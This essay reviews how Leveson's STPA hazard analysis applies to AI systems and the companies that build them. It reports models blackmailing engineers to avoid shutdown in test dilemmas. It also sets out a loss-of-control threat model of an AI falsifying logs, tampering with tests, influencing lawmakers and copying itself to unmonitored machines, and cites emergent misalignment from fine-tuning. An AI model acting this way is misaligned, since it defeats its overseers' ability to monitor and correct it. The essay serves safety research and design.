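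Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have assigned these responsibilities even if their public documents don't mention them. But they argue that outsiders should be able to verify the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, which correspond to legal obligations. They also acknowledge that other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards.

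Carlucci and colleagues say that STECA and STPA needed little adaptation, whereas Rismani and colleagues had to reinterpret the first step substantially. The difference may come from what each group studied. A company's chain of command resembles the organisations in Leveson's accident studies, while people disagree about what counts as harm from an image generator. Carlucci and colleagues also cite Simon Mylius (2025), who applied STPA to frontier AI with a focus on the loss of intellectual property.

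These trials support the claim that analysts can use the method on AI systems and the companies that build them. None of the groups used it to guide the development of a real AI system from first concept to release.

### AI systems that act on their controllers

A capable AI might persuade its operator to ignore an alarm and might tamper with its own test results. Leveson's tile robot could tip over or hit someone, but it could do neither of these things. Oliver Sourbut argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), an essay named after Leveson's book, that this difference sets AI apart. He presented the argument at Noeon Research's *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026*. Sourbut works at the Future of Life Foundation and previously modelled loss-of-control risks at the UK's AI Security Institute.

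Sourbut describes how AI could interfere with what a controller observes, understands, decides and does. It could falsify the logs a company relies on, sabotage research, influence lawmakers or copy itself to computers that nobody is monitoring. Those copies would be much harder to stop. One breach could make the next easier, so people might lose control gradually.

Sourbut concludes that safety engineering for AI may have to become more like security work, in which defenders expect an opponent to look for whatever they have missed. FRAM, a method for studying how everyday variations in work can combine to cause harm, is poorly suited to this. Carlucci and colleagues, who also used FRAM, note that it assumes people and systems are doing their best, not deliberately evading controls.

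STPA is a worst-case analysis, so it does not need that assumption, and analysts can include the AI's influence on its controllers in the control structure. Carlucci and colleagues list the loss of human control over a company's code and infrastructure as a loss, and an AI influencing the criteria the company uses to evaluate it as a hazard. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) also uses Leveson's theory to help safety staff identify how people could lose control of AI. Sourbut makes the objection using a control diagram of this kind, with company leaders and society above the AI.

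Adding a hazard to the diagram shows designers where they need a control, though it does not provide one strong enough to contain the hazard. For example, if an AI could edit the logs that its overseers read, the overseers would need another source of feedback that the AI could not reach. A company can set this up most easily before it gives the AI access.

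## Whether the method fits the training of learned models

Leveson's tile robot must not extend its arm until its legs are fully out, and its designers can write this constraint into the arm controller's program. Developers of a learned model cannot add a constraint this way, because training sets the model's parameters and no single parameter represents such a rule. They can make an unwanted action less likely but cannot simply forbid it.

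### Behaviour that does not divide into parts

In STPA, analysts examine and constrain each command separately. This suits a conventional drone, which has separate modules for perception, route planning and motor control. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) point out that a drone controlled by reinforcement learning goes straight from observations to actions. Its control logic is spread across the whole network, so analysts struggle to isolate the decision behind any one command.

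Training that targets one behaviour can also change others. Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further) on a small set of examples of deliberately insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) built on this experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and found the same effect in other conditions, including reinforcement learning.

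Fine-tuning can have such effects even when the examples are not malicious. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence for these effects, describes fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones. A language model graded the answers to eight open-ended questions and rated 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers, respectively, as misaligned. Another team had found 4.0% after fine-tuning on explicitly misaligned code. For the tile robot, the equivalent would be a new rule for its legs changing how it injected the tiles.

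Some researchers are trying to make models easier to separate into parts. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of parameters that developers can remove after training. A company could then release the model without that knowledge and offer the full version only to trusted users. The technique separates one body of knowledge from the rest, whereas STPA constrains commands in particular contexts, such as extending the arm while the legs are retracted.

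### Process models that nobody can read

Engineers can look up whether the tile robot's process model lists the legs as extended. They can also check that its software has a response to every input, as Leveson's rules for controllers require. They can do neither with a large learned model. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby accept that researchers have linked some clusters of artificial neurons to concepts, but consider this far from the understanding that safety engineers need.

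Bloomfield and Rushby also describe the failure inside the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds the classification switched between vehicle, bicycle, "other" and "unknown", so the car never determined where she was heading. In Leveson's terms, which they do not use here, the car had a faulty process model. Investigators could reconstruct it because the car's perception software passed labels to its other modules. A learned model that goes straight from camera images to steering need not produce such labels.

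Learned components also lack a complete specification. Engineers usually write down what each component must do, but the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US study of physical systems such as cars and medical robots, says that a learned component's training examples act as its specification. This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible combination of inputs. Engineers have to assume that the model will respond sensibly to cases between its examples. But the model may have learned an irrelevant pattern from them, as did a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs.

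Testing cannot make up for this when failures must be very rare. Bloomfield and Rushby give the rule of thumb that if a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has about an even chance of running another *n* hours without failing. A catastrophic failure in an airliner should happen less than once in a billion hours of flight. Showing this by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years.

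Aircraft engineers need far less testing because they also examine the design. If they are already 95% confident that the software has no faults, then after *n* hours without a failure, another 10*n* hours without one are likely. Developers of a learned model cannot gain that confidence by inspecting its parameters. Testing may still be enough for uses where an occasional failure does little harm.

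### Hazards that nobody can list in advance

Hazard analysis is easiest when an AI system has a specific job. Bloomfield and Rushby think analysts can often anticipate its hazards by imagining a careless or malicious person doing the same work. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Within a day, users had taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down. Bloomfield and Rushby say Microsoft should have foreseen this.

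*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) divides conventional safety engineering into eight steps. The first five run from describing the system's environment to checking that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. These steps are difficult for the developer of a general-purpose model, because the model has no defined job and the developer doesn't know where people will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building applications on the model must carry them out.

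The model may also develop abilities its developers did not expect. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from scraps of the language in English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says there is still no practical theory for predicting which abilities will emerge from which data.

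Developers can still set some constraints early, as Carlucci and colleagues propose. But a model can gain an ability during training without anyone deciding that it should, so its developers may not know when to repeat the analysis. The tile robot's designers do know, because the robot gains an ability only when they add one.

Developers therefore have to test for new abilities and behaviour as training proceeds. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first family of models whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training. One problem that surfaced was harmful behaviour in fictional dilemmas. In such tests, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

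### Guards around the model

Bloomfield and Rushby mainly propose relying on the model as little as possible. Engineers would surround it with *guards*, simpler components that check its actions and intervene when necessary. For example, a learned model might fly an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain area. A conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft is leaving the area, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. The engineers do not need to know why the model chose its course. They have turned the constraint into a rule for an ordinary controller, as the tile robot's designers did.

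This works only if the guard can detect danger. A guard for a self-driving car has to detect pedestrians, and the best way to do that is with another learned model. A simpler system that brakes when its radar detects an obstacle is easier to check, but it brakes abruptly and does not prevent most other kinds of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layering guards, so that a more sophisticated but less trustworthy one handles most problems and the crude one rarely has to act. Nuclear power stations are similar in that one system is meant to keep the reactor within safe limits, and another shuts it down if that fails.

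Engineers can also change the task. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus that runs on its own track does not need to recognise cyclists. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest this to make guards practical, but it also resembles Leveson's first step, which is to eliminate a hazard from the basic concept.

Guards for language models have the same difficulty with perception. A guard against racial bias may need a learned component just to detect that race is involved. Checking is easier when the output is a computer program or a plan, because conventional software can analyse it regardless of how the model produced it. Sourbut's objection implies that a guard must also withstand a model that tries to get around it.

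The National Academies reach a similar conclusion by comparing error rates. The best image-recognition model on a standard test was right 97% of the time, they report, while a common requirement for safety-critical systems is one error in a billion. Better training alone will not close this gap, so engineers have to build a safe system from unreliable parts. They can add other sensors, or have the model output an uncertainty estimate so that a car slows down when the model cannot identify an object.

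The National Academies also want each learned component to have a detector for unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can test such a detector on unusual cases held back from training, but they cannot check before release whether those cases resemble the unfamiliar inputs the detector will receive in use.

### A trial on a simulated drone

Senczyszyn and colleagues tried to adapt STPA to the model itself. In their method, RL-STPA, analysts divide a mission into phases, test the trained model on each phase, and use the hazards they find to change its training. They tested the method on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The hazards they listed included flying closer than 0.25 metres to an obstacle and failing to reach the destination.

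They trained the drone for 20 million time steps, using one reward function for the whole flight. They then divided the flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, but report results only for obstacle avoidance. In the basic test, the drone had to fly past a single tree to a target on the other side.

| Wind speed | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
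| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The drone's success rate was 90% with three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues treated avoiding an obstacle as a single command and applied STPA's four types of unsafe control action to it. The drone might fail to avoid a tree, swerve when there was no tree, react too late, or not swerve enough. After studying the flight paths, they attributed most of the failures at 9 m/s to swerving too little or too much.

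Senczyszyn and colleagues then revised the training by adding a stage of 3 million time steps at each wind level and changing the reward function to penalise the drone for flying too close to obstacles. This is the part of the method most like safety-guided design, because the hazards affect what the model learns. However, they do not report how the drone performed after retraining, so there is no evidence yet that the changes worked.

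The analysis also began after the first round of training. Wind is an obvious danger to a small drone, and an analysis at the concept stage might have led the developers to train with more wind from the start. Retraining a simulated drone takes little time, so the delay mattered little here, but it would matter more for a model that takes months to train.

A more serious problem is the definition of success. Even in still air with one tree, where every run counted as a success, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the limit allowed. Senczyszyn and colleagues note this but say it did not lead to a loss. By Leveson's definition, it was still a hazard. They nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to use in conditions close to those of its training, with wind of up to 4.5 m/s.

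There were also too few runs to support that conclusion. The drone succeeded in all 20 runs in still air. If the runs were independent and the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%. At 95% confidence, the result is therefore compatible with any failure rate up to that level. The success rate of 95% at 4.5 m/s, if it also comes from 20 runs, is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would need about 300 runs without a failure, which should be feasible in a simulator.

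### Choosing the training data

Developers can also consider hazards before training, when they collect the data, as in the PHASE guide. The National Academies describe a way to do this for physical systems. Engineers list the situations the system will face, such as turning across a pedestrian crossing, and specify how much data they need for each and how varied it should be. They can also change the training objective so that mistakes in the most dangerous situations count for more, because training otherwise tends to lower accuracy in rare cases to raise it in common ones.

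The most direct approach with language models is to remove hazardous material from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter first searched each document for a list of suspicious terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them, and the filter kept these without further checks. One version removed all the others, while in another, during the final stage of training, a small learned model checked them and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

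The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tested the models on biology questions related to weapons but harmless in themselves. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when they had to assess each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. Their general knowledge did not suffer noticeably.

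The filtering was also hard to undo. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that had received protections only after training. This resistance matters most when a company publishes a model's parameters, because anyone can then train it further.

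Removing the data is similar to replacing the toxic chemical in Leveson's tile robot example, though O'Brien and colleagues do not make this comparison. But it eliminates only the model's own knowledge. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model could use it, and a model with a search tool might find such passages itself. None of the protections they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage.

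O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could use this weakness to their advantage by keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users can access. Ordinary access controls would then enforce a constraint that is difficult to train into a model.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Other researchers who removed toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. Some useful abilities also depend on the same knowledge as dangerous ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives the example of defending and attacking computer systems.

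A later study by Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. When trained on token-filtered data, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

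Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, also found that filtering worked better on larger models, but they judged it less durable. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance, using about $80 of computing time for the largest model. They estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to obtain than the computing time, since the harmless set of documents and questions they used cost over $200,000 to make.

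Developers must also recognise harmful data before they can remove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs and filtering errors among the difficulties. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) show in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes an attempt to judge each example by its likely effect on a model trained on many others like it. Judging examples this way is closer to hazard analysis than searching for suspicious words is.

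### Writing down the intended behaviour

Developers can also specify how they want a model to behave. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants, but it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

The firm rules in Claude's constitution resemble Leveson's safety constraints, and its explanations resemble the reasons that engineers record in an intent specification. Anthropic does not present the constitution in these terms, and the resemblance is limited. An interlock on the tile robot physically stops the arm, while a rule in the constitution affects Claude only through training, so Anthropic has to test whether the model follows it. Unlike an intent specification, which is for engineers, the constitution explains the intended behaviour to the model itself, which has to apply the reasons to situations that nobody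 listed.

That is sensible, because no one can specify an answer to every input, but it makes the result harder to check. A developer who wanted to follow Leveson more closely could record which hazard each firm rule addresses, which training data teach it, which tests show whether the model follows it, and which guard would act if the model broke it. Engineers who later changed the data or removed the guard would then know which hazard to analyse again.
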